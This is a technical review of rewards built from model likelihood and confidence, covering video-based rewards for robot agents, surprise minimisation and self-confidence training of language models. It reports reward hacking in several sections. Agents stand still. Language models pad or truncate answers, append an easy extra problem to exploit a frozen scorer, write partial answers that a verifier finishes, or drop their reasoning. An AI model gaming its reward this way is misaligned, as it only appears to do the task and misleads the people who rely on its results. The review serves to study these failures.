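Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, criticise raw log-likelihood as a reward because it fell sharply on expert videos that the model had not seen in training, although the behaviour in them was just as good. They also found that its scale varied so much between tasks that it could outweigh the exploration bonus.

In their alternative, a video diffusion model generates a next frame from the recent history and scores that sample instead of the frame that actually came next. On average, this reward is the negative entropy of the model's predictions.

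This reward assumes that the model's predictions vary less after expert-like behaviour than after random behaviour, and tests on robot videos confirmed that they do. But it also directly rewards the agent for reaching situations where the model is certain, a preference that Escontrela and colleagues had listed as a possible weakness of VIPER. A history that leaves only one possible next frame gets the highest score, whether or not the agent is doing anything useful.

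Huang and colleagues combined this reward with the sparse task reward and a novelty bonus, weighting novelty at 0.95 and the video reward at 0.05 for nearly every task. Agents could get stuck in local optima with too little novelty, while too much could make a robot hand drop the pen it was turning. The combination beat the best alternative by 38% on seven gripper tasks and by 35% on three tasks with a robot hand.

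A later comparison gave the opposite result. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 16 simulated robot tasks, 12 from MetaWorld and 4 from ManiSkill. Every agent received the benchmark's sparse reward and a novelty bonus, and most also received a reward learned from video.

| Added video reward | Success on MetaWorld | Success on ManiSkill |
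|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND, which estimates progress | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR, their own method | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Adding either of the older rewards, VIPER or Diffusion Reward, gave worse results than adding no extra reward. Li and colleagues used the same reward weights for every method on a given task, so tuning the weights separately for these two might have narrowed the gap.

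Duplicating frames in expert videos, which shows the same images with less happening, raised VIPER's reward by 7.0% on one collection of robot videos and 5.3% on another. This test involved no training, so it shows an incentive to stand still but not whether an agent would act on it.

DiTaR's score φ_t, between 0 and 1, measures how well the latest movement fits the learned pattern for the task. The reward is the change in this score over four steps, φ_t − φ_t−4. Added up over an episode without discounting, almost everything cancels:

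total reward = (sum of the last four scores) − (sum of the first four scores)

The total can never exceed 4, however long the episode lasts. If the reward were φ_t itself, an agent could collect almost 200 by holding a well-scored pose for 200 steps. Because the reward is the change in φ_t, the agent gets nothing while it holds the pose. Duplicated frames lowered DiTaR's reward by 21% and 26%. Li and colleagues name three tasks on which rewarding the change clearly worked better in training than rewarding the level, and a fourth on which the two worked about equally well. DiTaR also scores a representation designed to leave out irrelevant visual detail, so rewarding the change explains only part of its lead.

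*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) extended VIPER to agents that look different from the experts, by first translating the agent's frames into the experts' appearance. Removing the exploration bonus improved some tasks but badly hurt others, including one in which a simulated cheetah runs. Without the translation, VIPER still worked fairly well with a change of colour, but its performance collapsed when the agent's body was thicker than the expert's.

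### Predictability as a test of physics

Video models can also score generated videos. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, rewarded videos whose later frames matched the predictions of V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta. V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed representation of those frames, so the reward measures similarity, not likelihood. They used it to steer generation and to choose among 16 candidates. With the video generator MAGI-1, this raised the score on a physics benchmark from 55.2 to 62.0. The benchmark compares where and when things move in the generated video with real footage, so still videos would not score well.

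On a different benchmark, where MAGI-1 generated videos from text alone, the share that an automatic judge rated physically consistent rose from 25.0% to 33.1%, but the share that followed the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. The reward does not depend on the prompt. Human raters also saw the gain in physical consistency, but almost no loss in following the prompt.

However, a video's predictability does not reliably show whether it is physically plausible, and stillness does not always make a video more predictable. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) replaced short stretches of video with a single repeated frame and found that V-JEPA 2's prediction error rose on average. They also rendered a falling ball that either stopped partway down or kept falling. The error was higher on average when the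 ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it.

Video models can also lose movement when they are trained without a likelihood reward. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a frozen reward model that had been trained on preferences between pairs of videos. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of movement fell from 68 to 28. Ordinary likelihood training, which uses no reward, can also leave a video model prone to repeating frames. In *RLVR-World* (2025), further training on measures of how well whole videos matched the real ones cut the repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%.

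### Agents that model their own past

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did without experts. Their agent earns reward for observations that resemble what it has already seen in the current episode:

1. Fit a simple probability distribution to the states seen so far.
2. Act, and take the log-probability of the new state as the reward.
3. Add the new state to the record and fit the distribution again.

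The policy also receives the distribution's parameters, so it can plan for how the states it visits now will change later rewards. If the distribution fits well, the expected reward at each step is minus the entropy of the states visited. The reward is also minus an entropy when a policy scores its own outputs, but here the environment adds randomness that the agent has to counteract.

In an unstable environment, an agent needs skill to keep its observations predictable. Careless play in Tetris produces a growing pile that keeps changing, while clearing rows keeps the pile low and the board familiar. The agent learned to avoid dying in Tetris as well as one trained directly to do so. In versions of the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty instead made increasingly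 strange piles of blocks and jumped off the cliff.

Berseth and colleagues measured instability by comparing agents with random play. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent's entropy was 11.9 below that of random play, and the novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 above it, so random play was already nearly as disordered as novelty-seeking play. In Berzerk, an Atari game, the figures were 2.9 below and 17.2 above, so random play was already nearly as predictable as the surprise-minimising agent's play. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

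In a calm environment, the agent's best policy is to find a state it can maintain and stay there. If the fitted distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, the log-density at its centre is −log(σ√(2π)), which rises without limit as σ shrinks. An agent that kept its observations constant would therefore receive ever higher rewards unless the programmers set a minimum for σ.

Agents trained to minimise surprise can learn to accept unfamiliar observations early on in return for predictable ones later. One agent did this in a maze where enemies chased it and a safe room lay behind doors that moved between episodes, but it discovered the room only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring.

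The method works when the states that surprise the agent are also the harmful ones, as with a full Tetris board. It also depends on what the agent observes, since a robot could make its view perfectly predictable in any environment by covering its own camera.

### The dark room

Critics have long raised a similar objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that organisms act to keep their surprise low, where surprise is the negative log-probability of what they sense. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, objects that to minimise surprise "you would stay in a dark room and never come out". Animals don't live like that, so they must want something other than low surprise.

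Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on a creature's own model of the world. People expect to eat, move about and meet others, so a long stay in a dark room would greatly surprise them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this as a difference between the entropy of a creature's states, H[S], and its long-run surprise under a particular model m, H[S | m].

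If q is the distribution of states the creature actually visits and p is the distribution its model predicts, the two quantities are related as follows:

average surprise = E_q[−log p] = H(q) + KL(q || p)

The dark-room objection considers only the entropy, H(q). The reply is that there is also a KL term, which grows when an agent's observations are improbable under its model. This is correct but incomplete, because the sum still includes the entropy, so the agent still gets some credit for keeping its observations within a narrow range.

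Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 40% to resting in its burrow, 25% to foraging, 20% to eating and 15% to being with others, and the animal divides its time in exactly these proportions. Its average surprise is 1.32 nats. If it rested all the time, its average surprise would be only 0.92 nats. An animal that minimises surprise would therefore stay in its burrow, even though the model accurately describes a varied life. To prevent this, the model must also give long rests a low probability, for example by predicting that hunger will end them.

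Whether an agent that minimises surprise stays in a dark room therefore depends entirely on the details of its model. Defenders of the theory largely accept this. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a human does not expect to spend long in a dark room, "although a bat might". *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* dismisses the objection by appealing to a model in which dark rooms "may or may not" be characteristic. This protects the theory, but it also means that minimising surprise alone does not predict whether a creature will leave the room. Some versions of the theory also reward actions that yield information, much as VIPER adds an exploration bonus.

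Someone has to supply an artificial agent's expectations. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues initialized the agent's distribution with a board they chose, and the agent built box and checkerboard patterns to match. VIPER's video model learned from experts that moved and completed their tasks, yet the robot arms stood still until the researchers changed the frame rate. Natural selection can correct a bad model in animals, because an animal whose expectations kept it in the dark until it starved would leave no descendants. A frozen video model doesn't change while the agent trains, so its mistakes last until someone notices what the agent is doing.

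## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A language model trained on its own confidence scores its own answers. It therefore has no outside standard, unlike VIPER's agents, which had a model of expert behaviour to imitate.

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward the model if its final answer matches. Collecting those answers takes a lot of human work, He and colleagues point out, and experts may not be able to supply them once models reach or pass expert level. People reward confidence instead because it could replace the known answers if models tend to be more confident when they are right.

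### Measures of confidence

Suppose the policy q writes an answer y with T tokens, and q_t is its distribution over the next token at position t. Researchers have used all of these as rewards:

- **Sequence probability:** q(y), the product of the token probabilities.
- **Mean log-probability:** (1/T) log q(y).
- **Negative token entropy:** −(1/T) Σ H(q_t), summed over the T positions.
- **Self-certainty:** (1/T) Σ KL(U || q_t), where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
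- **Majority voting:** 1 if y ends in the most common final answer among several samples, and 0 otherwise.

Majority voting is related to the other four. The share of samples that end in an answer estimates that answer's total probability, summed over every solution that reaches it. The answer with the highest total may not be the one reached by the most probable single solution. Suppose the model reaches the right answer through 60 different solutions, each with a probability of 1%, and a wrong answer through a single solution with a probability of 5%. The right answer easily wins the vote, but the wrong solution has the highest sequence probability.

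Self-certainty is the least intuitive of these measures. With V tokens in the vocabulary, its value at one position is

KL(U || q_t) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log q_t(j), summed over all V tokens j

Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to tokens it would never write. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17 nats and a self-certainty of 2.08. A model that gives two tokens almost 50% each and the other two one in a million each has a higher entropy (0.69) but a much higher self-certainty (5.87). A policy can therefore raise its self-certainty while still splitting its probability between a few good continuations.

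### Every certain policy gets the same score

Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log-probability is

E_q[log q(y)] = Σ q(y) log q(y) = −H(q)

Entropy is never negative, so the highest possible score is zero, and every deterministic policy reaches it. This includes a policy that always writes the same correct solution, one that always writes the same wrong solution, and one that always writes nothing.

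The policy's starting point determines which answer it becomes certain of during training. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the policy gives the right one with probability s. The slope of the score with respect to s is log(s/(1 − s)), which is positive above 0.5 and negative below it. Training therefore raises s to 1 if it starts at 0.6 and lowers it to 0 if it starts at 0.4. The two policies have the same score at the start (−0.67 nats) and at the end (0, the maximum).

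He and colleagues prove a similar result for majority voting. Let p be the current probability of the leading answer, and let b be the weight of a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best updated policy gives that answer the probability

p′ = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

At the optimum, the leading answer's odds grow by a factor of e^(1/b). If the answer that led at the start keeps its lead and every update makes some progress towards this optimum, the policy's probability of giving that answer approaches 1.

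They checked this on four maths problems, sampling 1,024 answers at every step. The most common answer to each problem stayed the same throughout. For one problem, its share of the samples rose from 6.6% at the first step to 99.0% after 50 steps.

### Gains followed by collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They then measured accuracy on problems from the AIME and from the AMC, an easier American maths contest.

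At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training on the true answers, or slightly better. Later, the voting reward kept rising but accuracy fell.

To try to prevent this problem, He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch settings, number of samples per problem and KL penalty for each of the five rewards. Training eventually made the model worse under nearly every setting. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted through one pass over the data with 8 or fewer. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards whichever answer is leading. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

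A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse under majority voting by only about 40 steps. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that this weight is too small to restrain the model much. Even if the penalty is always measured against the original model, the odds of the leading answer can still grow by a factor of e^200, or about 10⁸⁷. He and colleagues give a different explanation, that the reward and the penalty pull in opposite directions and make training swing between them.

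### Three ways to fail

Answer length explains much of the difference in how the rewards failed. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with probability 0.8, and the model then adds 90 filler tokens, each with probability 0.99.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.107 | −2.23 | −0.223 |
| The same with 90 filler tokens | 0.043 | −3.14 | −0.031 |

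The filler lowers the sequence probability but raises the mean, because it is more predictable than the answer.

In He and colleagues' runs, the model learned to exploit these biases. Rewarding sequence probability made its answers too short. Rewarding mean log-probability or negative token entropy made it pad its answers with repetition, because each copy of a phrase makes the next more predictable. With self-certainty or majority voting as the reward, performance declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass over the data. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so shortening or padding the working does not directly raise the reward.

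*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same biases in other models. When Qwen2.5-3B was rewarded with the summed log-probability, its answers quickly became shorter and less accurate. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was rewarded with the mean log-probability, its answers grew too long and training became unstable. Rewarding negative token entropy did the most damage. Qwen2.5-1.5B already repeated itself often, and after a few updates it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

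### How large the gains are

Zhao and colleagues had more success with self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and compared it with a copy trained on the true answers.

| Test | Before training | Intuitor | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
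| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Intuitor nearly matched ordinary training on maths and did better on code, although neither model had trained on code. The result for writing programs depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the Intuitor model scored 8.1%, lower than before training.

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths, but before training it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. It could hardly have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must already have had most of the ability.

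In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six instruction-tuned models with negative token entropy as the reward, a method they call RENT. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. RENT's largest improvement over the formatting reward was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0% to 27.0% with RENT and to 15.6% with the formatting reward.

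However, the models had trained on the same 30 AIME questions, though without the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training questions, and there RENT beat the formatting reward for three of the six models. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards. Its average score on five tests was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with random rewards and 57.7% with RENT, so about a third of the gain did not depend on confidence.

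These gains are compatible with the collapse that He and colleagues found, because the successful runs were short. Zhao and colleagues' main runs lasted between 50 and 117 updates. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over the data, rewarding negative token entropy led to about the same peak performance as rewarding self-certainty. Performance then declined steadily with negative token entropy but stayed near its peak with self-certainty. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that their method could fail catastrophically if a model is confidently wrong.

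### A fixed scorer and an updated one

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the scorer changes during training. They ran Intuitor once with a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer and once with the policy scoring itself as usual.

The policy learned to exploit the frozen scorer around the 100th update. After answering the question, it began adding a second problem that was already solved. Its answers suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. The extra problem was probably easy text that raised the average, like the filler in the table. The policy that scored itself did not do this, and its training stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

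Their own results with larger models make that conclusion doubtful. Qwen2.5-7B tended to answer the question and then start on an unrelated one, and training it with the updated scorer made this worse. Zhao and colleagues got stable training only after simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling 16 answers per problem. All the collapses in He and colleagues' experiments also happened while the rewards came from the policy being trained.

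Out-of-date rewards can still make training worse. When He and colleagues made many small updates using rewards from an earlier version of the policy, majority voting collapsed within 20 steps, though the same change barely affected self-certainty. An updated scorer may therefore delay exploitation for some rewards, but the entropy identity gives no reason to expect it to prevent collapse, because a policy that scores itself can always gain by becoming more certain.

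### When confidence tracks correctness

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model can improve by training on its own outputs, even though it receives no new information. A model can easily compute the probability of any answer it is given, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. It may therefore give good answers higher probabilities than bad ones and still seldom write the best one. Training can make good answers easier to produce.

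Their simplest method samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest log-probability, and trains the model to write it. They prove that with enough prompts and samples, the trained model puts most of its probability on the original model's most probable answer, provided that the original model has enough coverage, meaning that this answer is probable enough to turn up among the samples. If its probability is 10%, 50 samples will include it 99.5% of the time, but if its probability is 0.1%, they will include it only 5% of the time. They also prove that reinforcement learning can succeed with less coverage if it deliberately explores unusual answers.

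The theorem guarantees only that the model learns its most probable answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of that answer is a separate assumption. For most prompts, LLaMA-7B's most probable output was the empty string, so perfect sharpening would train it to return an empty string for those prompts. Poor coverage can protect against this, because 50 samples would rarely include an empty output.

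Picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding in tests of seven models on six tasks. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, assigned noticeably higher probability to correct answers than to incorrect ones on competition maths problems. But Zenn and Geiping later found almost no correlation between probability and correctness outside competition maths.

The link between confidence and correctness also varies between problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, training didn't change whether the model's greedy answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-scoring sample was usually correct.

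Training on one problem could also change the answers to others. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each of them separately. In every case, two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so sharpening was already known to help with them. The effect could presumably also spread to problems where sharpening does harm.

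Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, try to use confidence only where it is likely to be reliable. They know the correct answers, so they can measure how often the model solves each problem. Their method adds a reward for certainty on problems that the model solves more than 60% of the time, and a penalty for certainty on harder ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy by 2.9 points on the 2024 AIME and 1.3 points on the 2025 AIME, compared with GRPO on the correct answers alone. (The formula they print for certainty has the wrong sign, so it would do the opposite of what they describe.)

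### Sharpening without training

It is also possible to sharpen a model's outputs without training it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, leave the model p unchanged and draw samples from the power distribution, which is proportional to p^α for some exponent α above 1 and so sharpens whole texts instead of single tokens. Their method, power sampling, builds the text up in stages:

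1. Write a block of tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there on.
3. Compare the two versions and decide at random which to keep, with odds that favour the more probable one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then add the next block.

If p itself writes the new versions, the chance of keeping one in step 3 is

min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(α − 1))

The sampler always keeps a new version that is more probable than the old one. With α = 4, it keeps a version whose log-probability is 1 nat lower about 5% of the time. The samples follow the power distribution closely after enough repeats, but the number of repeats needed can be very large for long texts.

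Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on competition maths and sometimes beat it on programming. Power sampling also kept the samples varied, whereas GRPO made them less varied.

The fixed exponent probably helps preserve that variety. With α = 4, the biased coin from the start lands heads 83.5% of the time, so plenty of tails remain. Training on confidence, by contrast, can repeat the sharpening. Suppose each round uses the latest model as both the scorer and the reference, with a KL penalty of weight 1. Each round then squares the probabilities, so after ten rounds the exponent is 1,024 and the coin practically always lands heads. Repeated sharpening may also help explain why accuracy first rises and then falls during training, since a little sharpening can help even where a lot does harm.

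Later work has mostly tried to make power sampling faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds many texts in parallel. It was 7 to 40 times as fast as the original method and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the power distribution differs from the original model mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain, and concentrates the rewriting there. A paper that shares Karan and Du's main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states the assumption behind all of this work, that the more probable continuations of a prompt are also more likely to be correct.

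That assumption did not hold well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling with α = 4 to Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Power sampling was never much better than greedy decoding, which takes far less compute. It also increased the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The model was the same throughout, so seeking more probable text was enough to increase repetition.

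### Training on a few problems

Collapse under majority voting depended strongly on the number of training problems. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems without changing much elsewhere. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

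Even reinforcing wrong answers did little damage at this scale. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model became certain of the wrong answers, but its accuracy on the AIME and AMC tests still improved.

They therefore recommend confidence rewards for test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the questions it has to answer. Doing this on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC raised accuracy without a collapse. But it is "safe" only in the sense that the model keeps its ability on other problems. The model would answer those 32 difficult questions wrongly and with more confidence than before.

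Some models also withstand this training much longer than others. Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, did not collapse during the run. Being larger did not help Qwen3-4B-Base, which collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version. He et al. found that models that lasted longer before collapsing tended to gain more from later training on true answers, so a short training run that continues until collapse can help developers choose a model.

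A model can also judge its own answers without relying on its confidence in writing them. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model wrote a solution, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit mistakes in the checking, and the verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. Rewarding these verdicts worked much better than rewarding mean log-probability, but the base model was a reliable enough checker with only one of the two prompts tested.

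## Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a known answer

A model can be rewarded for the probability it gives to a known correct answer after reasoning about the question. The model writes the reasoning, but the scored answer comes from the training data. The model therefore can't get a perfect score by becoming certain of a wrong answer, as a model rewarded for its own confidence can.

The main advantage of this reward is that it doesn't require checking the policy's own answers. A short program can check the final number in a maths problem, but free-form answers in law or chemistry usually need a second language model as a verifier, and the policy may learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

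### How the reward works

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, proposed a method called VeriFree:

1. The policy reads a question x and writes its reasoning z, stopping just before the answer.
2. The training program adds the reference answer y* from the data.
3. The model computes the probability of each token of y*, given the question and the reasoning.
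4. The product of these probabilities, p(y* | x, z), is the reward.
5. After eight attempts at the question, training makes the reasoning with above-average rewards more likely. It also trains the model to write y* after each attempt's reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward.

The policy gains nothing directly from an empty answer or a repetition loop, because the reward scores only the known answer y*. The length of y* is also the same for every attempt at a question, so the policy can't raise its reward by making the scored text shorter or longer.

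Two weaknesses remain. The policy can raise its reward with any output that makes y* more probable, including a bare guess or no reasoning at all. It also supplies the probabilities, so it can learn to predict the reference answers regardless of the reasoning.

### Probability and log-probability

Suppose the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3 after some reasoning. If it then wrote an answer and a program checked for an exact match, the reward would be 1 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. VeriFree always gives a reward of 0.3. The average reward is the same, so VeriFree has the same objective as exact-match checking. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's training signal is never noisier than that of exact-match checking.

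Hard questions, where the reference answer is still very improbable, dominate training when the reward is the logarithm of that answer's probability, but have little effect when the reward is the probability itself. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 nats to the log-probability reward but only 0.009 to the probability reward. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.59 nats to the log-probability reward and 0.4 to the probability reward.

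The two rewards also treat guesses differently. Suppose the policy cannot work out the answer, and in such cases the answer is A 40% of the time and each of six alternatives 10% of the time. The policy can spread its probability in those proportions, or it can assert in its reasoning that the answer is A, which puts 94% on A and 1% on each alternative.

| Behaviour | Mean probability of the right answer | Mean log-probability |
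|---|---|---|
| Spreading the probability | 0.22 | −1.75 |
| Asserting A | 0.38 | −2.79 |

A probability reward favours the unsupported assertion, as ordinary answer checking would. A log-probability reward penalises it.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several such rewards on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters. These are their results for Qwen-2.5-3B on competition maths:

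| Reward | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, sampling at temperature 1 | Perplexity of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Checking answers | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |

The differences are small under greedy decoding, but under sampling the log-probability model is much less accurate, probably because it keeps some probability on every plausible answer. This also gives it the lowest perplexity, since it rarely puts high probability on a wrong answer.

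Dividing the log-probability by the length of the reference answer made little difference, because it changes only how much weight each question gets. *GeneralThinker* (2026), a later method, uses the log-probability without dividing by length.

### Rewards for longer answers

The product of token probabilities is practically zero for a long answer, so it gives almost no training signal. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by training only on answers of fewer than seven tokens.

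Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the mean of the token probabilities instead. In their example, the tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the mean only rises from 0.537 to 0.550. One unexpected word therefore does much less damage. The full reward is

reward = mean token probability with reasoning − mean token probability without reasoning,

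with negative values set to zero. The subtraction is meant to remove the advantage of answers that are easy to predict from the question alone. However, the subtracted score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels if training compares those attempts with each other, as GRPO does. Only the cut-off at zero can then matter, because it gives all harmful reasoning the same reward. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and by 2.4 on Minerva, a maths test.

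RLPR also drops questions on which all attempts get similar rewards. Replacing the mean with a likelihood based on the product had by far the largest effect, reducing accuracy on TheoremQA from 55.4% to 33.5%, below its level before training.

*NOVER* (2025) starts from the perplexity of the reference answer. If L is the mean negative log-probability of its tokens and the reasoning has n tokens, the adjusted perplexity is

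P = exp(L / (1 + log n))

NOVER converts P into a rank among the attempts at the same question, so that a few extreme values can't dominate. Depending on the task, either only the best attempt gets a reward or each attempt gets one based on its rank. An attempt also gets a bonus for every other attempt that was both longer and worse. If its format is wrong, it gets neither the reward nor the bonus.

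### Gains over checking answers

The table compares each method with a model trained with rewards from checking its answers. In the comparisons for VeriFree and NOVER, a verifier model checked the answers, and in the other two, a program did. RLPR's figures are averages over seven tests.

| Method | Model | Test | Before training | Checked answers | Likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
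| VeriFree | Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| VeriFree | Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| RLPR | Qwen2.5-7B | Seven tests | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |
| RLPR | Llama-3.1-8B | Seven tests | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| RLPR | Gemma-2-2B | Seven tests | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| NOVER | Qwen2.5-3B | WebInstruct | 18.4% | 18.3% | 28.1% |
| NOVER | Qwen2.5-7B | WebInstruct | 20.7% | 30.0% | 36.6% |
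| Log-probability | Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 17.1% | 42.7% | 43.3% |

MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions from many subjects, and WebInstruct of questions collected from the web.

Training with ordinary answer checking also produces most of the improvement over the untrained model. In the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, training with likelihood rewards gave scores between 0.4 points lower and 3.9 points higher than training with answer checking. This range covers both models and both maths datasets, with greedy decoding.

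The larger gains in NOVER's experiments partly reflect the checkers' poor performance. When a verifier model checked the answers, the policy learned to write only the first steps of a solution, and the verifier finished the calculation itself and marked the answer correct. When a general-purpose language model judged the answers leniently, the 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write vague answers, and its accuracy fell to 3.8%.

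Results from different papers are hard to compare. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, notes that a method's score depends on who or what grades the test. VeriFree roughly matched a verifier model in its creators' experiments, but Yu and colleagues found it 3.2 points worse than rule-based checking when they ran it on Qwen2.5-7B.

Yu and colleagues also tested the reward directly. They had people mark eight attempts at each of 50 general questions, then measured how often a correct attempt scored higher than an incorrect one. This happened about 90% of the time with mean token probability, 69% with a verifier model and 61% with a rule-based checker. The reward was also almost uncorrelated with response length. These are good results, but the attempts came from a model that had not trained against this reward, and a score that works well on ordinary text can fail under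 optimisation, as with the sentences that Golan and colleagues altered.

### When the reasoning disappears

The best-documented failure is that the policy stops reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained their models on mathematical proofs and on general instructions, both with long reference answers. With the log-probability reward, Qwen's reasoning before a proof shrank from an average of 226 tokens to five formatting tokens. The perplexity of the reference proofs fell from 3.27 to 2.77, the same value that ordinary fine-tuning reached without any reasoning. Rewarding mean token probability had nearly the same effect. With the plain probability reward, the reasoning before proofs did not get shorter, but only because the reward was too small to teach the model anything.

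On maths problems with short answers, the reasoning also became shorter at first under the log-probability reward, but it later recovered.

The reasoning probably became shorter early in training because longer reasoning initially tended to make the reference answer less probable, so the reward favoured short reasoning from the start. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent the decline with a stronger KL penalty and with a penalty for short reasoning. Both kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. They also tried first training the model to write the reference answers after its own reasoning. This kept the length stable, but the final model only matched ordinary fine-tuning.

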